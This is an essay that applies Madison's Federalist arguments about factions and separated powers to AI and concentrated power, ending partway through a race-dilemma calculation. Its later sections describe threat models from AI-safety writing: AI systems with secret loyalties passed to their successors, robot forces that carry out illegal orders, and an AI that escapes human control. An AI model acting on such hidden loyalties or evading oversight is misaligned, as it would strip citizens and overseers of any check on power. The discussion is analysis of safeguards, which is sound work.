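# Federalist No. 10 and Madison's checks and balances in arguments about AI and concentrated power

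## Madison's argument that a large republic controls factions

In Federalist No. 10, a newspaper essay of 22 November 1787, James Madison argued that a large republic full of competing interests would protect people from oppressive majorities better than a small one could. The essay was part of a series urging New Yorkers to support the proposed United States Constitution, which Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote under the shared pen name Publius. A later essay in the series, No. 51, deals with dividing power inside the government. Together, the two essays became the classic statement of how a free state might survive selfish groups and ambitious officials without relying on anybody's virtue. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply the same reasoning to controlling very capable AI systems. But Madison's claim in No. 10 is narrower than its reputation suggests, and he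 had already written down some of the best objections to it.

### The quarrel of 1787

Since 1781 the Articles of Confederation had joined the thirteen American states under a Congress that could ask them for money and obedience but could not compel either. In the summer of 1787 a convention in Philadelphia drafted a constitution for a much stronger national government, and the states then had to decide whether to ratify it. Opponents, known as Antifederalists, expected a distant central government to absorb the states, and they could cite the respected authorities in their support. The pseudonymous Brutus, in *Brutus, no. 1*, quoted the French philosopher Montesquieu, who held that a republic naturally has a small territory. Montesquieu thought citizens of a small republic could see what the public good was and notice when somebody abused it, whereas in a large republic it would get lost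 among a thousand private views.

Madison worried about what the American states, which were small republics, were already doing. In April 1787, shortly before the Constitutional Convention met, he listed his complaints in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. They included paper money, laws letting debtors pay in instalments, and the closing of courts to creditors. Paper money shows the pattern best. A legislature that answers to debtors prints notes and makes creditors accept them at face value. The notes then lose value, and debtors repay less than they borrowed, without anyone breaking a law or rigging a vote. Madison doubted that a Rhode Island assemblyman had ever cared how the policy would look in France or even in Massachusetts, since it was popular enough in his own state. Such laws alarmed Madison because they cast doubt on the basic republican principle that a ruling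 majority is the safest guardian of private rights.

### The argument step by step

In *The Federalist Papers No. 10*, Madison defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest that is opposed to the rights of other citizens or to "the permanent and aggregate interests of ...". A self-interested group is therefore a faction only if its aim is wrong by a standard independent of the opinions of the group, or even of most voters.

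Madison argues that faction can be cured by removing its causes or by controlling its effects. He sees two ways to remove the causes. One is to abolish liberty, which he compares to abolishing air because it feeds fire. The other is to give every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thinks is impossible. People reason badly, self-love biases their reasoning, and their unequal abilities leave them with different kinds and amounts of property. Property is the most durable source of division (creditors against debtors, landowners against manufacturers), but people will also fight over "the most frivolous and fanciful distinctions" when they have no substantial reason to fight.

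Madison doubts that decent legislators could keep the peace among these groups, because legislators are parties to the cases they decide. When they consider a law on private debts, creditors are on one side and debtors on the other, and the larger side wins. He adds that wise statesmen "will not always be at the helm". In the *Vices*, he considers the motives that might restrain a majority and finds each one weak. People forget that honesty serves their own interests. Concern for reputation fails because the majority itself sets the standard of public opinion by which others would judge it. Religion fails too, since he had seen assemblies acting on oath do things together that each member would have refused to do alone.

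Since the causes of faction cannot be removed, Madison turns to controlling its effects. The majority can defeat a minority faction "by regular vote". Such a faction can clog the administration or cause disorder, but it cannot rule under the forms of the Constitution. A majority faction is harder to control because it can win the vote. Something must keep a majority from sharing the same bad motive at the same time, or keep those who share it from acting together. A direct democracy, in which a small body of citizens meets in person, has neither defence.

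Madison argues that a republic, by which he means government through elected representatives, has two safeguards against faction. The first is that representatives may take a wider view than the people who chose them. He admits that the reverse can happen, with schemers winning office and then betraying the voters, but he thinks a large republic reduces this risk, partly because it has more good candidates for each seat. Any assembly needs enough members to prevent a cabal and few enough to avoid confusion, so the number of seats grows more slowly than the population. Suppose a small republic has 10,000 voters and 50 seats, and a large one has a million voters and 200 seats. If one voter in a hundred is fit for office, the small republic has two fit people for each seat and the large one has fifty. Madison also argues that a large electorate is harder to bribe or trick. In *Madison's Theory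 of the Republic*, the political scientist George Carey (1995) objects that a football coach at a school of 5,000 pupils has more talent to draw on than one at a school of 500, but may still pick the wrong players. Similarly, a larger pool of candidates gives voters the chance to choose well but no particular reason to do so.

Madison puts more weight on the republic's size. If you "extend the sphere", he writes, you take in more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive to oppress others. If it does, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. He adds that plotters distrust each other, and that this distrust slows them down more when a plot needs more people.

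### The thirteen states in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much of Madison's argument is arithmetic. Suppose thirteen states have equal numbers of voters, each state decides by simple majority, and the union decides by counting all the voters together.

| The faction's share of voters | States it rules | Its share of the union |
|---|---|---|
| 60% in three states, 20% in ten | 3 | 29% |
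| 60% in three states, 47% in ten | 3 | 50% |
| 55% in all thirteen | 13 | 55% |
| 70% in eight states, 30% in five | 8 | 55% |

The top row shows the case Madison had in mind. The faction governs three states outright, and creditors there have no recourse. In a vote of the whole union, the faction has 29% and loses. The second row shows the margin of safety, since the faction's share in the other ten states would have to grow from 20% to 47% before it tied nationally.

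If the faction has 55% in every state, size gives no protection. The faction wins each state and the union, and adding a fourteenth state of the same kind would change nothing. Differences in opinion from place to place protect the people in the top row. A large territory helps only by making those differences likely.

The bottom row shows a case that admirers of No. 10 seldom show. Five states had voted the faction down, so their minorities were safe under separate governments, but under the union the faction rules them too.

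### Where the argument moves power

Madison's remedy in No. 10 is to move decisions from thirteen small governments to one large one, although people often cite him as a supporter of dispersed power. He was blunter in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a private letter of 24 October 1787, where he used the whole argument about size to defend a national veto over state laws. The convention had rejected that veto by a bare majority. Madison thought a specific ban on paper money would not be enough, because a legislature intent on injustice could always find another means. He believed the central government needed a power that reached "all cases whatsoever". He wanted interests to be dispersed within a single electorate. His other writings offer support for having many independent centres of authority, but No. 10 on its own supports the opposite case.

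Madison also offers very little against a seizure of power by a few. He relies on the regular vote to stop them, but a vote stops only people who accept its result. He knew this but left the reasoning out of No. 10. Seven months earlier, in the *Vices*, he had written that a minority may be "an overmatch for the majority" once matters come to force. He argued that one third of the people could conquer the other two thirds if they had the military skill and the great fortunes, and that they might also recruit those too poor to have a vote.

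In *A Preface to Democratic Theory, Expanded Edition*, first published in 1956, Dahl (2013) finds little anxiety about minority tyranny at the convention or in the Federalist essays, compared with an acute fear of majorities. In *James Madison*, Dahl (2005) describes how experience of the new government convinced Madison that the greatest threat in the American republic came from a minority. No. 10, the most famous statement of his theory, therefore addresses a danger he later considered less serious. This is a serious limitation for anyone who fears a small group with a decisive technology, and their argument has to rely mostly on No. 51, which is about officials and their ambitions.

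### A republic can also be too large

Madison wrote in the letter to Jefferson that the doctrine holds only "within a sphere of a mean extent", a qualification he left out of the published essay. In too small a society, oppressive combinations form too easily against the weaker party, while in too large a one the people may find it too difficult to form a "defensive concert" against their rulers. He also described his policy as the tyrant's old maxim, divide and rule, put to a better use.

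This follows from the mechanism. If distance and mutual suspicion keep a bad majority from organising, they will also hamper a good majority that needs to organise against its own government. No. 10 discusses a middle size only for the number of voters each representative should have. Madison did not address the more serious problem in print, and even in the letter he judged that the United States fell within the middle range without explaining how to tell where that range lies.

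Six days before that letter, Brutus had argued that it did not. He wrote that the people of Georgia and New Hampshire would not know one another's views and so could not act together to replace their representatives. Free government, he argued, needs representatives who know what their constituents think. In a country of nearly three million people, and soon many more, an assembly large enough to know this would be too large to do business, and a smaller one would leave power with a few. Voters who knew little about their rulers would not trust them, and without that trust the government could not count on citizens to help enforce the law, so it would need a standing army. The highest offices, with control of troops and revenue, would attract ambitious men whom nobody could hold to account.

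Brutus and Madison largely agree on the facts, since both expect a large republic to contain clashing interests. Brutus thinks these will cause deadlock and wants citizens whose manners and interests are similar. Madison replies in the letter that a people with the same interests is "altogether fictitious", and he is surely right, since even small Rhode Island had debtors and creditors. Brutus has the stronger argument on accountability. Madison answers that the states would handle local matters and the union only the great ones, which helps with a representative's ignorance of local conditions but not with citizens' need to unite against the holders of the great offices. Brutus's prediction that no free republic could long survive on such a scale has proved wrong, though it took a civil war to keep the United States together.

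### Who decides what counts as a faction

Distinguishing a faction from an ordinary majority requires knowing which rights it violates, and Dahl objects that Madison never listed them. Dahl restates the theory as a chain of definitions and hypotheses, with tyranny defined as the severe deprivation of a natural right, and then points out that Madison's contemporaries agreed about natural rights only in the abstract. Madison, for example, counted the abolition of debts among the "improper or wicked" projects, but a farmer about to lose his land might have considered it just.

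Carey defends Madison by saying that he believed in an objective common good, and that critics who reject this belief have not refuted the argument built on it. This seems correct as an account of Madison, but it leaves a practical difficulty, because a large republic obstructs any majority whose support is patchy, whether its aims are just or unjust. Carey himself asks why good majorities would not run into the same obstacles. He answers that on most questions most legislators have nothing at stake, so they can act as a jury between the parties who do, and a jury will tend to let fair proposals through. This answer is ingenious, but it is more Carey's construction than Madison's text. By Carey's own account, it also works only while government does rather little, because few legislators remain disinterested once government distributes benefits to everyone.

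Dahl's other complaint is that Americans credit their constitution with effects that come from their society. Wikisum's *Preface to democratic theory* is a set of graduate students' notes on his book, and its archivist does not vouch for their accuracy. According to the notes, Dahl held that a large country can still produce a stable majority, and that no constitutional design prevents tyranny where the social conditions are missing. The row with 55% everywhere already illustrates the first point. The second is a weaker objection to No. 10 than it may seem, because Madison also relies on society there. As Carey observes, he mentions no constitutional institution except representation as a barrier to majority factions. Madison and Dahl rely on different social conditions, though, and a country could have plenty of either without the other. Madison relies on there being so many interests that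 none prevails, while Dahl, if the notes are right, relies on agreement about basic values, which rules out most of the ugly options before anyone votes.

### Slavery

Slavery is the hardest case for Madison's argument, and he raised it himself. In his *Speech in the Federal Convention, June 6, 1787*, where he first urged the delegates to "enlarge the sphere", he listed examples of oppression from history, including one based on the "mere distinction of colour", which he called "the most oppressive dominion ever exercised by man over man". Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he then helped to write obliged free states to return people who had escaped from slavery and barred Congress for twenty years from ending the slave trade.

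Two parts of Madison's argument failed in the case of slavery. He expected a minority to protect itself by joining with others to outvote its oppressors, but enslaved people had no vote. Slaveholders were a minority of the national electorate, so the regular vote should have defeated them. It did not for more than seventy years, partly because of the variety of interests. A minority that cares intensely about one matter can get its way when other groups each care mostly about something else. At the convention, South Carolina and Georgia were, as Madison told Jefferson, "inflexible on the point of the slaves", while other delegates had other things they wanted more.

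In Madison's defense, South Carolina would probably not have freed anyone sooner if left to itself, and abolition eventually came from the larger republic, though through war. Madison also wrote in the *Vices* that where slavery exists, republican theory becomes "still more fallacious".

### Cheap communication

Modern communication weakens half of the argument in No. 10, that oppressive majorities fail because their members live far apart and cannot find each other. Distance no longer hides a majority's strength from its own members. The other half still holds, since the faction in the top row has 29% of the union however well its supporters can communicate. Carey leaves open how far better communication and travel have offset the country's growth, but he notes that industry and technology have enormously increased the number of distinct interests.

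The figure of 29% could still change, because communication can spread a passion to new places. Madison lists both property and attachment to rival leaders among the causes of faction, and he expected a factious leader to "kindle a flame" in one state but fail to spread it to the rest. Communication doesn't change how people make a living, so divisions of property should hold up fairly well. Loyalty to a leader spreads much more easily, and a faction based on it might grow from 20% to 47% in ten states without any change in people's material interests.

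However, people in Georgia and New Hampshire can now learn one another's views in an afternoon. Madison feared that citizens of a very large republic would be unable to unite against an oppressive government. Uniting is easier now than it was in 1787, at least where the government does not control the means of communication.

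## Separated powers, and what happens when AI can replace officials and soldiers

No. 10 largely leaves unaddressed the danger that officials might ignore the voters. Madison dealt with that danger in three essays he published within nine days of each other in early 1788.

Most of the state constitutions relied on written limits on what each part of the government could do. Madison, in *The Federalist Papers No. 48*, dismissed such clauses as "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution said that nobody should exercise the powers of more than one department (legislature, executive or courts), but the legislature decided lawsuits itself and directed the executive's daily work. The judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their living, so they were in no position to object. Madison took this example from Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who remarked of the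 legislature that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. In Pennsylvania, a Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to ask whether officials had obeyed the constitution. It found that the legislature had already violated the right to jury trial and changed judges' salaries when the constitution forbade it.

### Means and motives

In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison begins by requiring that each department have "a will of its own". Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the other departments, and should not depend on those departments for pay. Taken strictly, this would mean separate popular elections for everyone, including judges. He makes an exception for judges because their work needs special qualifications, and because a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed him.

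Independent departments might still let one another's abuses pass, so Madison wants officials to have both "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist encroachment. A veto is one such means. The motive is ambition, so the design does not depend on public spirit, though that would help. A senator who enjoys power will object when a president takes over the Senate's business, because the senator becomes less important as a result.

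Madison argued that each branch of government needs defences that match the danger of attack from the others. He thought the main danger came from the elected legislature, because its powers were broad and hard to define and it controlled the money. He therefore wanted to split it into two houses, chosen in different ways, and to strengthen the executive. For those who now fear that the executive is too powerful, the same principle would favour strengthening the legislature and dividing the executive instead.

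Madison ranks all these devices below elections, calling dependence on the people "the primary control on the government" and the internal checks "auxiliary precautions". Federalism adds another check, because the people first divide power between the national government and the states, then divide each share among separate departments.

### Thirty thousand soldiers against half a million

In *Federalist, no. 46*, Madison considers the possibility that all this fails and the federal government turns an army on the people. He reckoned that no country could keep more than one in a hundred of its inhabitants under arms, which for the United States meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 regular soldiers. They would face a militia of nearly half a million citizens, led by officers from their own ranks and directed by the state governments. The militia would be roughly 17 to 20 times the size of the army.

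Madison assumes that every soldier in this army obeys the federal government, so the protection has to come from people outside the army. His calculation also depends on the army being no larger than one hundredth of the population. An army in 1788 drew its recruits, food and pay from the same population it would have to subdue.

Madison closes with a dilemma. If the federal government depends on the people, that dependence will restrain it. If it does not, it will lack their confidence, and the states, with the people's support, will easily defeat it. The claim that the states would win depends on his arithmetic.

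Madison's argument across the three essays depends on five conditions. He more or less takes one of them, time to react, for granted. His plotters would need a long run of treacherous officials and a steady military build-up, while the public watched "the gathering storm".

| Condition | What Madison relied on |
|---|---|
| Separate wills | Different ways of choosing officials, and pay that rivals do not control |
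| Real blocking power | The veto, control of money, two legislative houses |
| Motives tied to the office | Officials who lose importance when their office loses power |
| Time to react | Preparations for a seizure of power that are slow and visible |
| Rulers' dependence on many people | Elections, and an army too small to defeat an armed population |

### Officials who serve a party first

Madison expected ambition to make officials defend the powers of their own office. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, that party loyalty can override this motive. According to the summary of their case in NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, it is fantasy to expect Congress to check a president out of institutional pride when one party controls both, as has happened more often than not since 1832. They do not expect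 the courts to fill the gap, because judges generally uphold what a president does with Congress's authorisation or silent consent. In 2004, for instance, the Supreme Court accepted Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force as a sufficient basis for military detentions.

The law professor Cass Sunstein admired the article but thought parts of it were overstated. He pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who tried to defend Congress's powers under a Republican president, though without much success. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, objects more generally that conflicts within parties also matter constitutionally. They surely do, but they are a reliable check only to the extent that the president's party is divided.

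In *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government*, Bednar (2002) finds a similar weakness in federalism. The president, the House and the Senate all want to please voters. If paying for extra police lets them claim credit for less crime, all three will support it, even where policing is the states' job. States can protest, but protesting is burdensome, each state would rather leave it to the others, and some may welcome the federal programme. Bednar therefore looks to judges, who do not need votes. Levinson and Pildes give reason to doubt that judges will resist a united government, although they write about presidential power rather than the boundary between nation and states that Bednar studies.

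These objections are mostly about motive. A Congress controlled by the president's party still has the power to pass laws and control spending, and could use it against the president if its members changed their minds.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

AI might remove not only the motive but also rulers' need for other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They start from much the same fact as Federalist No. 46, that rulers need other people, though they do not base their argument on the Federalist essays. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse. Davidson and his coauthors have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can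 run robots that replace soldiers.

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group over the law and institutions. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Developers rush to train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. Rulers would then no longer depend on the cooperation of many human soldiers. Losing that check matters because few people now expect an armed population to defeat tanks and aircraft. Forethought argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A plotter would not have to automate the whole army, since a few battalions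 have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest from intervening.

A secret loyalty is harder to notice, because the AI system appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. That executive could order the company's AI systems to build the same loyalty into their successors, and so on until an army buys one. The departments would then no longer have separate wills. Congress, the courts and the army could each choose their own AI systems and still all rely on ones secretly loyal to the same person. They would also lose their time to react, because they would see no sign of the problem. Forethought expects detection methods to improve along with concealment methods, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit.

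Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities that everyone else lacks. A president with the best hacking system might disable some military machines and take over others. The legislature would still have its legal powers, but its votes could not stop the president unless somebody could enforce them. Exclusive access also makes preparations to seize power easier to hide. Raising a private army today takes a long time and involves many people, some of whom would reveal the plan. Automated designers and factories might equip a force quickly with nobody there to report it.

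The evidence so far consists of arguments and scenarios, and the military scenarios require AI that can do most of what soldiers do. In May 2026, Cullen O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter wrote in Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the best AI systems had yet to fundamentally transform how the executive branch works. Forethought's argument also overstates how reliably human staff check power. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by people without this kind of AI. Human refusal is an unreliable check, and an AI army that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better one.

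Another objection is that somebody has to carry out the replacement, and the people who would lose by it can still refuse at that stage. Hadshar discussed this in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She accepts that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, but thinks resistance might still fail to form. War or unemployment could distract people, growing wealth could buy off influential people, and the public could mistake a permanent shift for ordinary corruption. She also thinks elections could continue without deciding much, because citizens whose labour nobody needs would have little to bargain with.

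### A president freed from human limits

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on a coup or on AI far beyond today's. He argues that practical limits have restrained American presidents more than constitutional limits have. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and even the most diligent president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Everything else goes to officials who may delay, misunderstand or quietly resist. An AI model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never considered.

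Much of what worries Rozenshtein would be lawful. AI could detect every breach of the immigration or tax rules, and a president who punished all of them would only be enforcing laws Congress had passed. But Congress set harsh penalties assuming that officials would apply them selectively. Rozenshtein also describes how AI could help a president prolong emergencies, flood the public with tailored messages, and hide military decisions behind secrecy and technical complexity.

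He reports that Project Maven, a US military system for analysing video, lets 20 people do what used to take 2,000. In No. 46 the army was outnumbered by at most about twenty to one, so a gain in fighting power a fifth as large as Maven's would have made up the difference. But analysing video is much easier than holding a city, so a gain in one doesn't imply a similar gain in the other.

Rozenshtein suggests that slow, divided and independent-minded officials may help protect Americans from tyranny. Madison only partly supports this view. In No. 51, he approves of arranging lower offices so that each can check another. But in 1789, as Rozenshtein recounts, Madison proposed that the president alone should be able to remove the heads of departments. His main checks operate between the branches, and Americans may have come to depend on bureaucratic friction that he never planned.

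One of Rozenshtein's examples also fits his thesis badly. A military AI system detects an intrusion at 3:47 a.m. and disrupts foreign military networks within three minutes. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later that day. Congress has lost its time to react, but the president has also lost control. Such speed moves decisions into the executive branch without necessarily letting the president make them.

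### Testing the remedies

A safeguard is more than a parchment barrier if someone has both the power and the motive to enforce it against a ruler who objects. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that a leader would find some hard to remove alone, that other powerful people would resist losing them, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity.

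**AI that obeys the law before leaders.** Jordan Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, a short book on governing an automated society, notes that human employees sometimes refuse or expose illegal orders. In the chapter *Rapid fire governance*, he proposes giving government AI the same duty that soldiers and federal employees have to refuse unconstitutional orders. Forethought makes a similar recommendation. If AI could be trained to do this, the training would be more effective than a written rule, because the system would refuse without waiting for a court.

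This remedy depends on training, which somebody can change, so it works only while someone outside the chain of command controls retraining. Madison's judges could disappoint the people who appointed them because they held their posts permanently, but an AI system that its commander can retrain has no such protection. Forethought relies partly on contracts, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. That helps only if the supplier can refuse, and Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not when the Department of Government Efficiency used its openly available Llama model to sort federal employees' replies to an email. The law may also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, and obeying it would not prevent the total enforcement Rozenshtein describes.

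Buying military AI from several suppliers helps guard against a company that builds a secret loyalty into its machines, because other companies' machines could oppose them. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all use the same AI project to design their systems, or that project could subvert every system. Using several suppliers doesn't protect against a treacherous commander, because they can all deliver robots that obey the same person. Forethought therefore also wants to divide command. Different officers could control different groups of machines, or orders to a large force could need several approvals, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

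Dividing the machines among several suppliers may still not be enough to prevent a coup. If a few battalions can seize power while the rest stand aside, a supplier with a quarter of the machines might succeed too, unless somebody is ready to order the other three quarters to fight.

**AI for the legislature and the courts.** Fisher wants Congress to have AI as strong as the executive's and as much total computing power. The courts would also have strong AI, and automated inspectors would read everything the executive's AI systems take in and produce. Rozenshtein suggests more modest help, such as reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, but he doubts that expertise would create the will to act. A congressional majority from the president's party could ignore even excellent inspectors.

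Levinson and Pildes offer a useful addition. NYU Law reports that they would give the minority party its own oversight tools when one party controls the government. An opposition with AI inspectors would have a strong reason to publish what they found. Without a majority, however, it could document a violation but not stop it, much like Pennsylvania's Council of Censors.

**Cutting off payment for computing.** Fisher's boldest proposal would let Congress suspend payment for the computing that runs the executive's AI if it discovered unconstitutional conduct. Congress would have to act quickly, because he thinks a month's delay might allow the equivalent of years of subversion. His chapter does not mention Madison, but this is the most Madisonian of the four remedies, since it gives a rival institution its own means of resisting the executive.

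American law makes it awkward for Congress to use its control of funding against the executive. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court barred Congress from reversing executive decisions by a vote that never goes to the president for signature or veto. Congress could get round this by funding the executive's AI for only a few weeks at a time, so that the money would run out unless Congress renewed it. But the computers could keep running after the money ran out. The government might own the data centres, or a friendly company might let its debt build up. Someone would still have to switch the machines off, and the people who could do so might already have been replaced by automation.

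Legislators might also hesitate to leave the country undefended in a crisis. Madison similarly worried that an absolute presidential veto might go unused on ordinary occasions and be abused on extraordinary ones. A power to suspend particular systems would be easier to use than one that shut down everything.

Congress would have more leverage before the machines were in place. Automating an army takes a long series of purchases, and during that time the executive still depends on human soldiers and officials. Congress could refuse to fund autonomous forces until the law divided command over them, and it would not have to act within minutes. But it would have to keep refusing while a rival power automated its own army, and Forethought expects such competition to produce rushed deployments.

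## Arguments for and against dividing control of advanced AI

Congress can bargain over an automated army only while the president still needs people to fight and to run the government. Some writers on AI therefore want to act earlier, by preventing any company, government or AI system from gaining sole control of the most capable AI.

The argument for dividing control has two premises. The first is that anyone with sole control of very capable AI could escape every other check, because they would no longer need anyone who might refuse them. The second is that nobody's virtue is a sufficient safeguard against the abuse of such a position. The conclusion is that several independent parties should hold this AI or be able to block its use.

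In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) support the first premise using an assumption their opponents make. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) assume that the first state to build it could defeat any other military. Katzke and Futerman reply that the few people running the system would then have the same advantage over everybody else in their own country, so liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of those few. They do not argue that superintelligence will be this powerful. If AI improves gradually and spreads through many economies, perhaps nobody will gain sole control, and then the premise never applies.

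The second premise is Madison's, but people also arrive at it independently. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak (2026) applies it even to a benevolent AI that looks after humanity like a parent. He credits checks and balances for the survival of the United States, since its presidents were not all saints or geniuses, and concludes that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

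Even if both premises are true, they show only that sole control is dangerous. For the conclusion to follow, divided control must also be less dangerous, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is.

### Large power and unchecked power

People who worry about concentrated power sometimes mean that one party has too much of it, and sometimes that nobody can stop that party. The second worry is more serious. A company that ran the world's only superintelligence would have enormous power, but that power would be checked if a court and a legislature had to approve each major use. Dividing control among ten companies would provide no check if each could release a dangerous system without anyone's permission.

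Andy Hall, a political economist who studies constitutional design, sees unchecked power as the problem common to three threats. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026), he imagines a company too powerful to regulate, a government that uses AI to make opposition impossible, and an AI system that pursues its own goals and cannot be stopped. He names Madison among the thinkers who studied how to restrain rulers. As an example of a missing check, he cites the AI company Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. He calls it "enlightened absolutism, written down", since Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can change it at any time.

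Hall also warns against conflating the three threats, and this warning matters more than the label they share. A court with reliable police can restrain a company, but it has much less power over a government that commands the police. An AI system that had escaped human control would have no reason to obey the court.

### A "Madisonian architecture"

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the most direct use of Madison, citing both No. 10 and No. 51. It proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and businesses, without claiming that the systems are conscious or deserve rights. A system qualifies if others have to organise their behaviour around its decisions and cannot easily bypass it, as when a bank freezes an account because a fraud detector flagged it.

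One proposal for governing AI has a distributed layer and a central one. In the distributed layer, local communities could veto the use of an AI system after assessing its effects, and open, public and private developers would compete. People could override high-stakes AI decisions, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would lapse unless renewed. In the central layer, oversight bodies could demand evidence, and those who deploy AI would have legal duties to act in the interests of the people affected. This layer would also ban AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing, and provide publicly owned AI so that the state and citizens did not depend entirely on companies.

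These mechanisms differ widely in how much they help people resist. The local veto lets people resist directly. An authority that expires unless renewed is even easier to resist, because its opponents only have to wait. Competition among developers gives customers an alternative, but nobody can use it to stop a developer.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues translate Madison's liberty into "aspiration", meaning the capacity to innovate and flourish, and his power into "stability", meaning the capacity to hold together and avoid ruin. In their scheme, a good policy scores highly on both. No. 51 offers some basis for this, since Madison wants a government able to control the governed and obliged to control itself. But he did not treat liberty and power as two goods to be balanced. He argued in No. 10 that liberty also feeds faction, and in No. 51 he treated power mainly as a danger to contain.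 They also credit Madison with seeing that pure distribution "fragments into chaos", but his main worry in No. 10 was oppression by majorities.

The translation also loses Madison's concern with motive. *The Digital Gorilla* lists many ways in which each actor could check the others, from strikes to antitrust law, but says much less about why the officials in charge of these checks would use them. The paper also accepts that temporary centralisation may be necessary when AI capabilities advance quickly. If the first premise is right, that is the worst time to trust a central authority to give back its powers. The paper does recommend expiry dates for emergency uses of AI, which would help if someone outside the central authority could enforce them.

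### The case for fewer hands

One argument against dividing control of advanced AI is that, if a system can design new weapons or build an even more capable system, every additional owner is another person who might use it that way. Defenders would have to stay ahead of every kind of attack, since a single weapon that nobody could stop would be enough to defeat them. Preventing people from building one in secret might require close surveillance of every large computer and factory, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that dividing control was supposed to prevent.

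Past balances of power may also be a poor guide to competition between owners of advanced AI. Weapons used to change slowly enough for rivals to catch up, but AI may keep inventing new means of attack too quickly for that. Each owner would then have a reason to strike first and to skip time-consuming safety work.

One argument against dividing control is that a secure ruler might behave better than several competing ones. On this view, much historical cruelty came from fear of overthrow, competition for resources and bad information. A ruler whom nobody could threaten, and who had an honest and very capable AI adviser, would lack these reasons to mistreat people. Even a ruler with only slight goodwill would make everyone rich, because doing so would cost the ruler almost nothing. People who take this argument seriously don't claim that such rule would be safe, and they concede that a sadistic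 ruler would be a catastrophe, but they think wide ownership of advanced AI would probably be worse.

The argument about dangerous weapons is strong, and Barak accepts that the risks are real. He replies that governments have often used real threats to take away freedoms, and that the trade looked bad in hindsight. His examples are the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era and the terrorists whom the National Security Agency pursued before Edward Snowden's disclosures. These are a fair warning against exaggeration, but neither involved a weapon that a small group could use to kill millions. A better reply is that defences improve too, since one person's AI might design a vaccine against a virus that another's designed. Nobody knows whether attack or defence will have the advantage, and the answer could easily differ between viruses and computer attacks.

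The argument about the secure ruler is much weaker. King Leopold II of Belgium governed under a constitution at home while his personal regime in the Congo killed and mutilated people for rubber. The same man ruled both countries, but only Belgium had a parliament to restrain him. A supporter of concentration would answer that a ruler with AI would not need the rubber. That is true, but a ruler who did not depend on his people would also have less reason to treat them well. He could also choose an AI adviser that flattered him. And before becoming secure, he would have to win a contest for power, the kind of experience that makes people worse according to the same theory.

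A narrower rule, which doesn't require guessing any ruler's character, is that people should not gather more power than they can keep out of the wrong hands. Marcus Aurelius was by most accounts a good emperor, but his son Commodus inherited the same office and was a terrible one. The rule permits a strong central institution if its founders have a credible plan for handling succession and preventing theft and internal corruption. George Washington helped to create a powerful presidency and then gave it up after two terms, which set an example for his successors. Under this rule, an AI company that hopes to reach superintelligence first because it cares more about safety would need to explain what would stop a government from seizing the system, a spy from copying it, or a later chief executive from using it differently. Saying that it hires good people would not be enough by Madison's reasoning,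 because he argued in two essays against relying on the good character of those in power.

### Racing for sole control

Supporters of a national race often say that restraint is pointless because a rival would carry on. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reasoning works. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so if it is concerned with its own survival, it would build the system.

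But the 20% depends on what China expects the United States to do. Katzke and Futerman model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their invented payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so even a fairly suspicious state should hold back. This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning the race alone. If that value were 9, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were more than 10, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

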